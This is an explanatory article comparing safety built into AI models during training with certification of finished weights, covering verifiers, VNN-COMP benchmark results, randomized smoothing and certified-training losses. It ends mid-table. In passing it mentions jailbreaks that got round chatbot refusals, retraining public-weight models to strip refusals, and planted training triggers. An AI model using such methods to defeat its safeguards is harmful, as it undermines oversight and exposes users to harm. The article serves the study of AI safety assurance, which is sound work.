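# Building safety into AI models during training, or certifying them afterwards

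## What is the difference between building safety in and certifying it afterwards?

An AI model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. No engineer writes the resulting behaviour as rules, so a developer can't point to a rule to show that the model is safe. Developers can support a claim of safety in two broad ways, by shaping the training so that it produces safer weights or by taking the finished weights as they are and gathering evidence about how the model behaves.

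### How a model comes about

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of a general-purpose model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean data. During pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not yet fit for any particular use. Developers then refine it in post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the training on smaller, chosen datasets. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce outputs and adjust the weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. Finally, they integrate the model into a product (with a chat window, web access and so on), release it, and monitor and update it.

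Developers can work on safety at almost every stage of building a model. Before pre-training, they can remove material such as virology papers so that the model does not learn certain dangerous skills. The main technique in post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training adjusts the weights to favour highly rated ones. Adversarial training exposes the model to deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's refusals), and trains it to handle them properly. Unlearning algorithms try to suppress a skill that the model already has. Bengio and colleagues describe such safeguards as "baked into the model parameters" and distinguish them from external ones, such as filters on the model's inputs and outputs. Testing can happen at several points, because developers typically alternate between post-training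 and tests until the results satisfy them.

The two approaches can be distinguished by what they do with the model's weights. Building safety in means changing the data, objective, constraints or architecture that produce the weights. Certifying afterwards means taking the finished weights as fixed and gathering evidence or proof about how the model behaves. "Afterwards" means after a given set of weights exists, which can be long before release. A team that tests a model with adversarial attacks and then resumes training does both. An output filter may make the product safer, but it does neither, because it doesn't change the weights or provide evidence about them.

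### Three grades of evidence

Evidence must support a precise claim, which is called the specification. In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) define it as a precondition φ on the inputs and a postcondition ψ on the outputs. A model f meets the specification if f(x) satisfies ψ for every input x that satisfies φ. In *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) write this as f(φ) ⊆ ψ, which means that every output the model can produce on the specified inputs is in the set of acceptable outputs.

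Suppose a car has a camera network that must recognise red lights. Kwiatkowska and Zhang reproduce a dashboard photograph of a red traffic light in which turning a single pixel green makes a network classify the light as green.

A deterministic guarantee is a proof that the specification holds for every input in a stated set. Suppose the set contains one photograph of a red light and every variant in which each pixel value changes by at most 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. This limit is called the perturbation radius, ε, and here it is 2/255. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values, each with up to five settings, so there are up to 5³⁰⁷² variants (a number with more than 2,100 digits), too many to test one by one. A program called a verifier instead computes limits on the network's output across the whole set, usually with a technique called bound propagation, and can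 thereby prove that the network classifies every variant as "red".

The proof also covers only a narrow set of pictures. It excludes the one with the single green pixel, which changes one pixel by far more than two steps, and a new photograph of a different light. Singh and colleagues call this kind of property local. Global properties, which do not depend on a particular test picture, would be stronger, but they are hard to write down for images because an individual pixel has no clear meaning.

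A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure but doesn't give certainty about each input. Suppose engineers pick 3,000 red lights at random from the roads where the car will drive, and the network recognises them all. If its true error rate were one in a thousand or worse, the chance of recognising all 3,000 would be at most 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, just under 5 per cent. The engineers can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on those roads is below one in a thousand.

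*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives a larger version, in which a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in probably has a failure rate below one in a million miles. The test supports that claim with only 63 per cent confidence, because a car that fails once per million miles on average still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without failing. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three million failure-free miles. The paper's own reservation is that the bound may stop applying if other drivers get used to autonomous cars and grow more aggressive around them.

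Empirical evidence is a record of tests passed or attacks that failed. For example, testers might film red lights in fog, put stickers on the lamp housing and run an attack program overnight without finding an error. Such tests are useful, and may even be more informative about sabotage than the 3,000 random lights, since saboteurs do not choose at random. But they give no estimate of the risk from anything nobody tried. Dalrymple and colleagues point to ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got round within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation.

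They also propose a finer scale, from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Ad-hoc tests are at level 1 and automated attack tools at levels 4 and 5. Level 9 requires a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, with formal proof as the special case in which the limit is zero, and level 10 also requires that people can read and check the proof. They consider only levels 8 to 10 strong guarantees. Putting proofs and probability limits on one scale is convenient, but it obscures a difference that matters against attackers. A proof covers even the worst input in the set, while a limit on probability averages over a distribution of inputs.

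### Early work can prove nothing, and late work can be strict

Safety work done earlier in development may change a model more deeply, but it doesn't provide stronger evidence that the model is safe. Reinforcement learning from human feedback alters the model's weights without establishing how the model will behave on any set of inputs. People rate only a sample of answers, so it remains unclear what the model will do with a request unlike those in the sample. Bengio and colleagues cite findings that chatbots are more likely to take harmful actions in languages that are scarce in their training data. Adversarial training has the same gap, because developers need specific examples of failure to train against. One crowd-sourced effort collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

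A formal proof, by contrast, can come after training. Dalrymple and colleagues stress that their approach does not depend on how the AI system was produced. If the verifier can establish that the system meets the specification, the guarantee holds even when nobody understands how the system works internally. A verifier for neural networks needs the weights and the specification, but not the training history.

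Certified training requires work both during training and afterwards. As Singh and colleagues describe it, the training program runs a verifier at every step, uses the output to compute how far the network is from satisfying the specification, and adjusts the weights to reduce that distance. This makes the network more likely to meet the specification and makes it easier to prove that it does. The finished network still needs a separate proof, for practical reasons. The verifier used in training has to be fast and simple, because it runs at every step and the program has to calculate gradients through it, so it can fail to prove things that are true. Its calculations also apply only to the training images, and to weights that change again at the next step.

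Someone must then run a stronger verifier on the final weights. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains on one set of pictures, then certifies on another with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Its main result is certified accuracy, the share of the second set for which the verifier proves that no change within the radius alters a correct answer. It also reports the share on which a standard attack program found no error, which can never be lower than certified accuracy. When the attack finds no error on a picture but the verifier doesn't certify it, the verifier either found a flaw that the attack missed or failed to finish.

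Verification sometimes fails to finish. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of six image networks, all trained with certified training. Its designers ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture, and used the results to assemble 60 problems of mixed difficulty. In 18 of the 60, the verifier ran out of time. The training may well have made the network robust on those pictures, but a user who has to rely on it has no proof of that.

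### "Make AI Safe" and "Make Safe AI"

Some researchers don't draw the line at the weights. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a position paper from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, divides safety research into two camps. "Make AI Safe" improves safety after a model has been developed. The paper puts alignment fine-tuning in this camp, including fine-tuning with human feedback, along with red-teaming (a search for inputs that make a model misbehave) and guardrails. "Make Safe AI" designs systems to be safe by construction. Examples include formal guarantees of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose, and Tool AI, which keeps systems from forming their own goals.

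If methods are classified by whether they change the model's weights, two of these placements change. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it builds safety in, however late in the process it comes. Formal proofs about a finished system certify it afterwards, however it was built, although Sun and colleagues classify them as safety by construction. Their classification is also inconsistent, because the lowest of their five levels of "Make Safe AI" consists of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they had put in the other category a few pages earlier.

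The wider literature doesn't use these terms consistently either. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also regard post-training as late. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, they object to developers who consider human values only in a "cursory post-training stage", and ask for equal care at every stage from data collection onwards. Bengio and colleagues list verification tools among the techniques for developing safer models.

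The choice of boundary matters in practice because a proof or test result applies only to the exact weights examined. If developers later fine-tune the model, even to make it safer, the certificate no longer describes the model in use. In their development cycle, Singh and colleagues therefore check the network against its specifications, fine-tune it if it falls short, and check it again. They repeat the cycle when the inputs in use drift away from the training data. The problem is larger with language models because developers keep updating them after release, and anyone who downloads a model with public weights can retrain it to remove its refusals. Classifying both fine-tuning and red-teaming as things done to a finished model makes it easy to overlook that fine-tuning invalidates the red team's findings.

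Sun and colleagues criticize both approaches. They argue that fine-tuning, red-teaming and guardrails work against known risks but are reactive, brittle and expensive, and cope badly with unforeseen ones. Safety by construction, they argue, struggles in open-ended environments because designers cannot anticipate every new objective, attacker and condition. This second criticism is fair, and it applies to every specification. For example, the proof about the red light did not cover the single green pixel because nobody had included it in the set.

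Sun and colleagues' remedy is "safe-by-coevolution", in which a system retrains continually against a simulated attacker while a verifier checks the results. They argue by induction that if one version of the system lies within a defined safety margin, and every update turns a safe version into another safe version, then all later versions are safe. The argument is valid, but it depends on the premise that retraining never makes a safe system unsafe, which a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use) would have to establish. They put this premise forward as a hypothesis and report no experiment that supports it.

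### What to compare

Comparing methods requires knowing what guarantee each one provides, meaning both the grade of the evidence and the specification it refers to. But a comparison based on guarantees alone would favour some useless models. Singh and colleagues mention a classifier that gives the same answer for every input, which makes it perfectly robust but very inaccurate. Similarly, a camera network that always answers "red" would pass every test described above (the proof, the 3,000 random lights and the night of attacks), but the car would never cross a junction. A comparison therefore also needs to include capability cost, the useful performance that a safety measure takes away. For classifiers, the usual metric is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the model gets right.

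The last measure is scale, meaning the size of the largest model on which a method has been shown to work. Singh and colleagues report proof methods that handle networks with up to a million neurons, or with more than 100 layers. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that mathematical proofs of safety did not yet scale to large general-purpose models, while adversarial training, which provides no proof by itself, was used on almost all of the leading ones.

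## Can a finished neural network be proved safe?

Verifiers can prove narrow properties of finished networks, and now do so routinely for networks with up to a few million parameters. Most of this work concerns local robustness. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define a network f as locally robust at an input x with correct label y if f gives its highest score to y for every input x′ within a perturbation radius ε of x. The proof about the red traffic light was an example.

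A verifier reduces this requirement to a question about one number. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class, and the network classifies x′ correctly as long as its margin over every rival is positive. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore write the problem as a minimisation:

minimum of f_y(x′) − f_i(x′), over all x′ within ε of x and all classes i ≠ y

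The network is robust at x if the minimum is positive. If the minimum is negative, the x′ that produces it is a counterexample, an altered input that the network gets wrong.

### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Most of the networks that people verify consist of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU computes max(z, 0), so it passes a positive number through and replaces a negative one with zero. If we knew which units were on or off, the whole network would be a linear function and its minimum would be easy to find. But every unit that can switch within the input set doubles the number of combinations. A standard test case, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 units, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations.

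A cleverer algorithm might skip most of these combinations, but probably not in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method for it would also solve a huge class of other problems quickly. One of these is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a logical formula makes all of its clauses, such as "a or b or not c", true. Nobody knows an algorithm that does this quickly for all formulas, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

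ReLU networks can express such formulas directly. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) equals 1 when the clause "a or b or not c" is true and 0 when it is false. The network needs one unit per clause, plus a few more to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. It can then reach a certain output exactly when the formula has a solution. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a benchmark of 100 networks built this way, from formulas with up to 100 variables. Several verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier.

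A sound but incomplete verifier never declares a false property proved, but it may return "unknown". A complete verifier always reaches the right answer given enough time, but it may take too long to be practical. The best tools start with fast, incomplete methods and add a search that makes them complete.

### Bounding the margin

Interval bound propagation is the simplest incomplete method. It starts with a lowest and highest value for each input and computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer could take. It repeats this layer by layer until it has a range for the output, which takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network.

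A network with two inputs and two hidden units shows how this works and how it fails. The hidden units are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin is the first unit's output minus the second's. The input is (0.5, 0.2) and ε is 0.12.

1. x₁ lies between 0.38 and 0.62, and x₂ between 0.08 and 0.32.
2. x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.46 and 0.94, and x₁ − x₂ between 0.06 and 0.54. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
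3. The margin is at least 0.46 − 0.54 = −0.08.

A lower bound of −0.08 doesn't prove the network safe or unsafe, because the true minimum could be on either side of zero. The bound is too low because it combines two situations that can't occur together. The first unit reaches 0.46 only when x₁ is 0.38, and the second reaches 0.54 only when x₁ is 0.62. When the program replaces each unit's value with a range, it loses the information that both depend on the same x₁.

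Linear bound propagation keeps that information. For each unit, the program stores a linear expression in the inputs instead of two numbers. Both units in the example are always on, so the margin is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Since x₂ is at least 0.08, the margin is at least 0.16. This is the true minimum, and it proves that the network is robust.

The linear bound is exact here only because neither ReLU can switch. When a unit's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, no single linear expression matches the ReLU, so the program encloses it between two straight lines. Kwiatkowska and Zhang give them as

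αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. Every choice of α gives a valid lower line, so α,β-CROWN adjusts α by gradient ascent, unit by unit, to get the tightest final bound it can.

If ε grows to 0.19, x₁ − x₂ ranges from −0.08 to 0.68 and the second unit can switch on or off. The upper line is then about 0.895(x₁ − x₂) + 0.072, which guarantees only that the margin is at least −0.02. The true minimum is 0.02, so the network is still robust, but the linear bound no longer proves it.

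Other verifiers, such as PyRAT and CORA, enclose the possible values in zonotopes, which are many-sided shapes that also represent how units depend on each other. Kwiatkowska and Zhang rank intervals, zonotopes and general polytopes in order of increasing precision. More precise shapes take more computing, so intervals, which take the least, are attractive for use in a training loss.

### Splitting the problem

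When the bounds are too loose to settle the question, the verifier uses branch and bound to tighten them. It splits the problem into parts, computes new bounds for each, and splits again wherever the result is still unclear. It can split the range of an input or treat the two states of a ReLU as separate cases.

In the example with ε = 0.19, one split is enough. If x₁ − x₂ is positive or zero, the second unit is on and the margin is 2x₂, which has a minimum of 0.02. If x₁ − x₂ is negative, the second unit is off and the margin is x₁ + x₂, which can't be less than 0.32. These are the only two cases, and the margin is positive in both, so the network is robust.

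| ε | Interval bound | Linear bound | Bound after one split | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.16 | not needed | 0.16 |
| 0.19 | −0.36 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.21 | −0.44 | −0.08 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

At ε = 0.21 the network is not robust, because the input (0.5, −0.01) lies within the radius and gives a margin of −0.02. No method could prove robustness here, but a good one would find this counterexample. The largest radius at which the network never scores the wrong class above the correct one is 0.2.

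In a real network, thousands of units may be able to switch, and splitting on all of them would bring back the exponential number of cases. The verifier therefore tries to choose the splits that tighten the bounds most, and drops a branch as soon as its lower bound is positive. α,β-CROWN processes many branches at once on a graphics processor and adds the constraint from each split to its bound calculation. For smaller networks, it can also pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser, with a 0-or-1 variable for each ReLU that can switch.

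The 2026 competition shows how much the search adds. One entry, SuperSimple, deliberately left out the search and ran only an attack program followed by linear bounds. On the 186 ACAS Xu problems, it proved 54 properties, according to Ladner and colleagues, while the best verifiers proved 139 and found counterexamples for the other 47.

### What verifiers can prove in practice

The competition, VNN-COMP, is the best public record of what these tools can do. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost, the strongest of which has a single graphics processor with 24 gigabytes of memory. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and scores zero if it runs out of time. The time limits within one benchmark normally total at most six hours.

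In 2025 the organisers ranked seven tools on 25 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first, settling 2,575 of the 2,699 problems in the main track, or 95 per cent. This somewhat overstates the field's progress, because 1,080 of the problems concern tiny sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters. The table gives the results Kaulen and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN on six of the benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
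|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 137 | 38 | 25 |
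| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Almost all of the 124 unsolved problems in the main track came from image classifiers: 71 from CIFAR-100, 25 from TinyImageNet and 27 from a benchmark with deliberately short time limits. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude pictures that a basic linear-bound method could already verify, so α,β-CROWN can settle a larger share of ordinary test pictures than the table shows.

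The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 network is about 2,000 times as large as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled every problem on it. Some of those problems allow only a single pixel to change, and few units can switch on or off when so little of the input varies. The result shows that verifiers can process a network of that size, but not that they can prove it robust to changes across the whole of a typical photograph.

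The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 30 benchmarks and 3,618 problems. α,β-CROWN won again, settling 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. That is a slightly lower share than in 2025, but the main track now included several harder benchmarks, such as the vision transformers. On the same two CIFAR-100 networks, it settled 160 of 200 problems, up from 129. On the 60 problems of mixed difficulty from networks with certified training, it settled 38, with an average time limit of six minutes per problem.

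Vibecheck took second place. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It settled 3,108 problems in the main track, only 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, which builds on years of research. If AI agents can produce competitive verifiers this quickly, a shortage of programming effort is unlikely to limit the field for long, though verification would still take exponential time in the worst case.

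### How far to trust a proof

A proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports "proved", users have to trust its code. The 2025 competition therefore included 50 false properties with hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN found every counterexample, but NeuralSAT, which came second overall, wrongly reported 12 of the properties as proved, and CORA did so for 18.

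Rounding is another source of error. Mathematical bounds usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and different machines may round differently. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of one millionth. On CIFAR-100 a tool called NNV reported 190 of the 200 properties as proved, far more than any other entrant. All 190 counted as correct under the strict scoring, but 19 counted as wrong with the tolerance.

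In 2026 the organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN, none for Vibecheck and 94 for NeuralSAT. They hope eventually to require verifiers to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. Until then, a developer who relies on a proof in a safety case would be wise to run a second verifier with independently written code.

### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to verify than ReLU networks. Their attention layers compute how much each part of the input should influence the others, using exponentials, divisions and products of two quantities that both depend on the input. Even fixing every ReLU as active or inactive would not make the network linear, so the verifier needs additional approximations, each of which loosens the bound.

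The competition's two vision transformers have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, two or three layers and three attention heads per layer. Their designers deliberately kept them small and replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with one that is easier to verify. The models classify small pictures into ten categories and get about 60 per cent right. The property to be proved was robustness to changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value, half the radius in the traffic-light example. In 2025 α,β-CROWN proved it for 125 of 200 pictures, PyRAT for 83 and NeuralSAT for 67. The designers had already removed pictures on which a strong attack succeeded, so many of the 75 that α,β-CROWN did not prove robust probably are.

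Verifiers can handle larger transformers when very little of the input varies. In another benchmark, an image generator produces a picture and a second network estimates the distance to a car in it. The generators have 500,000 to 68 million parameters, and some are vision transformers. Only five input numbers can change, each within a small range. In 2025 three verifiers settled all 21 problems, proving nine and finding counterexamples to 12. Three members of the NeuralSAT group have since proposed ZonoGPT, a method meant as a step towards verifying large GPT models.

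A language model with a trillion parameters, about the size of the largest models with public weights, is more than ten million times as large as the competition's small vision transformers. Even with a verifier fast enough for a model that size, someone would still have to define the property to be proved. "No pixel changes by more than 1/255" is a precise condition on a picture. Nobody has a comparable definition of all the ways to ask for help with a weapon, or of all the answers that would provide it.

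The safeNLP benchmark shows how researchers currently get round this. One part covers chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and another covers medical questions. The designers take a sentence, generate variants with typos, changed words and paraphrases, and use an existing language model to turn each variant into a point described by 30 numbers. They then draw the smallest box that contains all these points and use a verifier to try to prove that a small network, with 128 hidden units, classifies every point in the box correctly.

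α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems in 2025, but in 647 of them it found a counterexample, even though the designers had trained the networks against attacks within such boxes. A counterexample here is a point in the box, and it may not correspond to any real sentence. The proofs have the opposite weakness. They cover the small classifier but not the language model that turns sentences into numbers, so a new paraphrase can land outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. For the language model itself, developers have to rely on statistical tests and attacks.

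### Certifying a classifier by vote

Randomized smoothing avoids these limits on size by ignoring what happens inside the network. It needs only the ability to run the classifier many times. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describe the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
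2. Run the classifier on every copy and count the votes for each class.
3. From the counts, compute a lower confidence limit p₁ for the winner's true share of the vote and an upper limit p₂ for the runner-up's.
4. Return the winning class, together with the certified radius

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Shifting the input by a distance of less than 0.64 cannot alter the outcome of the vote. The method works because a small shift moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. In the worst case, a shift of 0.64 lowers the winner's share from 90 to 50 per cent, where another class could draw level.

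Length here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This makes the radius hard to compare with the verifiers' ε. Changing every value in a 32-by-32 colour picture by 2/255 gives a distance of 0.43, which the certificate in the example covers. The same change per value in a 224-by-224 picture gives 3.04, which it doesn't cover. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distance of only 1.73 in a picture of any size. A strong enough certificate could therefore rule out the attack that turned one pixel of a traffic light green, which the proof with a limit of 2/255 per value did not cover.

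The resulting guarantee covers the worst change within the radius, as a proof does, but there is a small chance that the random noise produced a misleading count. The user sets this chance in advance. The guarantee applies only to the vote, and the classifier by itself may still fail on a tiny change, so the developer has to deploy the whole voting procedure.

Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy pictures, and a divided vote gives a small radius or none. Training the classifier on noisy data helps, but it changes the weights. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that it is enough to put a denoiser, a separate model that removes noise from pictures, in front of an off-the-shelf classifier. The classifier then sees nearly clean pictures, and its weights stay as they are. Smoothing can therefore certify a classifier that has already been trained, and the certificate can improve whenever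 someone releases a better classifier or denoiser. Researchers have also begun to extend certificates to reinforcement learning and to models that predict quantities.

This method requires a lot of computation at run time. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the user accepts a 0.1 per cent chance of error. Even if the classifier gives all 1,000 noisy copies the same label, the formula gives a radius of at most 1.23. With 100,000 copies, all given the same label, the radius is 1.91, only 55 per cent larger for a hundred times the computation. Each copy requires a full run of the classifier, and of the denoiser if there is one. A developer with enough hardware can process the copies in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. This could hardly be practical in a car that needs an answer many times per second. The method also makes the classifier less capable, because more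 noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the picture.

Cullen and colleagues also object to how people interpret certificates, and their objection applies to verifiers too. A certificate gives a distance within which the predicted class can't change, but it doesn't establish that the class is correct. If an attacker has already altered a photograph of a red light so that the network classifies it as green, the method may well certify "green". This causes no trouble on a test set, where researchers know the right labels and count only correct answers towards certified accuracy, but nobody supplies the label on the road. Cullen and colleagues conclude that users can reliably act only on the absence of a certificate, which signals that the prediction is fragile.

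That conclusion is a little too harsh. If a developer knows that the original input was clean and correctly classified, and that an attacker can't change it by more than the radius r, the certificate does rule out a successful attack of that kind. But it doesn't cover attacks outside the stated set, such as rotating the picture or planting a hidden trigger during training. Publishing certificates may also help an attacker, who can use the radius to skip regions where no successful attack exists, so Cullen and colleagues recommend that developers show them only to trusted users.

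## What does training for provability gain, and what does it cost?

A verifier can prove robustness only for a network that is robust, and ordinary training rarely produces one. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness with results up to August 2022, reports that effective attacks find an error near almost every input of a normally trained network. Developers who want proofs therefore have to train their networks differently.

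### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ with the lowest average loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are. Training for robustness replaces the loss on each example with the highest loss that any permitted change to the input could cause:

minimum over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ maximum of L(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

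Here x is a training input, y is its correct label, and L is usually the cross-entropy loss. With two classes, this loss equals ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the margin of the correct class over the other. The loss is close to zero when the margin is large, 0.693 when the two classes score equally, and higher when the network is wrong.

Finding the maximum inside the brackets is as hard as exact verification, and training would require doing it for every example at every step, so the training program uses an estimate instead.

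Adversarial training underestimates the worst case. The program runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), and trains on the altered input it produces. PGD starts at a random point within the radius, takes several small steps that increase the loss, and returns to the nearest permitted point whenever a step goes outside the radius. A better attack might have found a more damaging input, so the true maximum loss may be higher.

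Basic certified training overestimates the worst-case loss. It computes a lower bound on the margin, as a verifier would, and uses that bound in place of m in the loss, so the true worst-case loss can't exceed the result.

### Four training losses

In their 2026 study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues compare four methods, which differ in how they estimate the worst case.

IBP training uses interval bounds. To keep training stable, the program starts with ε at zero and raises it gradually. In the original version, the program did this over hundreds of passes through the data, while also shifting the emphasis from the ordinary loss to the interval loss.

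CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and tighter linear bounds for the output. Training can also shift to plain intervals as ε grows.

SABR first runs an attack and then computes interval bounds for a small box of radius τε around the altered input. The method is the same as IBP at τ = 1 and the same as adversarial training at τ = 0.

MTL-IBP computes the interval loss and the adversarial loss and combines them as α × interval loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

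SABR and MTL-IBP don't always overestimate the worst case, because SABR leaves out most of the permitted inputs and MTL-IBP mixes in an underestimate. This doesn't weaken the proof, since a verifier checks the finished network separately.

The two-unit network from the previous section shows how the estimates differ. Its margin is ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the input is (0.5, 0.2) and ε is 0.12. The table uses τ = 0.25 and α = 0.1, and assumes that the attack finds the worst point.

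| Training method | Margin in the loss | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.513 |
| Adversarial | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.16 | 0.616 |
| MTL-IBP | 0.16 and −0.08 | 0.628 |
| SABR | 0.10 | 0.644 |
| IBP | −0.08 | 0.734 |

The true worst loss is 0.616. The attack finds it here because the network is tiny, but in a large network nobody can be sure that the attack has found the worst loss.

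### Why the loosest bounds train best

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) reports that training methods based on intervals consistently beat those based on tighter bounds. This is surprising because IBP gives the worst estimate in the table.

One explanation is that tighter bounds are harder to optimise. Gradient descent works well when a small change in the weights causes a small, predictable change in the loss. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues measured how smoothly different bounds change with the weights in networks that classify handwritten digits. They found that the bounds from CROWN, a linear method, jump more often than those from the other methods they tested. For each ReLU that can switch on or off, CROWN sets the slope of the lower enclosing line to 0 or 1, depending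 on whether the unit's range lies mostly below or above zero. A tiny change in the weights can therefore flip the slope and make the bound jump. DeepZ, a zonotope method, had no jumps, but its bounds became extremely sensitive to the weights early in training.

The other explanation is that interval training changes the network until interval bounds on it are tight. In the two-unit network, x₁ cancels out of the margin, but interval bounds don't account for the cancellation. A network that computes 2·ReLU(x₂) gives the same margin near this input without cancellation. Since x₂ is at least 0.08, interval bounds prove a margin of 0.16 for this network, which is exact.

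At this input, both networks have an ordinary loss of 0.513 and an adversarial loss of 0.616, so neither ordinary nor adversarial training favours either network. The interval loss is 0.734 for the first network and 0.616 for the second, so interval training moves the weights towards forms like the second.

Mao, Müller and colleagues measure this effect by tightness, the width of the narrowest possible output range divided by the width of the range that intervals give. For two linear layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the narrowest range extends |W₂W₁|ε to each side, and the interval range extends |W₂||W₁|ε. In the original two-unit network, where both units stay on, these are 2ε and 4ε, so the tightness is 0.5, compared with 1 in the rewritten network.

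They also prove when intervals are exact for two linear layers, whatever the input box. For each pair of an input and an output, the products of the weights along all the paths between them must have the same sign (or be zero). The paths from x₁ in the original network have products of 1 and −1, which violates the condition. In a network with ten inputs and ten outputs, the overall effect of each input on each output can be positive or negative, but the condition leaves only 19 of these 100 signs free. This rules out many useful functions, which helps to explain why provable networks are less accurate.

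Their measurements on a four-layer network fit this account. The network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures in ten classes. At a radius of 2/255, adversarial training gave a tightness of 0.001 and a clean accuracy of 81.2 per cent, while IBP gave 0.803 and 63.0 per cent. SABR had a tightness of only 0.182, but it beat IBP on both clean accuracy (75.6 against 63.0 per cent) and certified accuracy (57.7 against 51.3 per cent). IBP evidently makes networks tighter than they need to be at this radius, because modern verifiers can make up for loose intervals by splitting the problem. There was less to gain from looser networks at 8/255, where SABR's tightness rose to 0.950 and IBP's to 0.977, and both certified about 31 per cent.

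### What one verifier can prove about each kind of network

The fairest test of what certified training gains is to run the same verifier on networks that differ only in their training. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, did this with CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network. They retuned the training methods and gave the verifier MN-BaB up to 1,000 seconds per picture. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. For ordinary training, they report only clean accuracy.

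| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | No error found by attacks (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.27 | – | – |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
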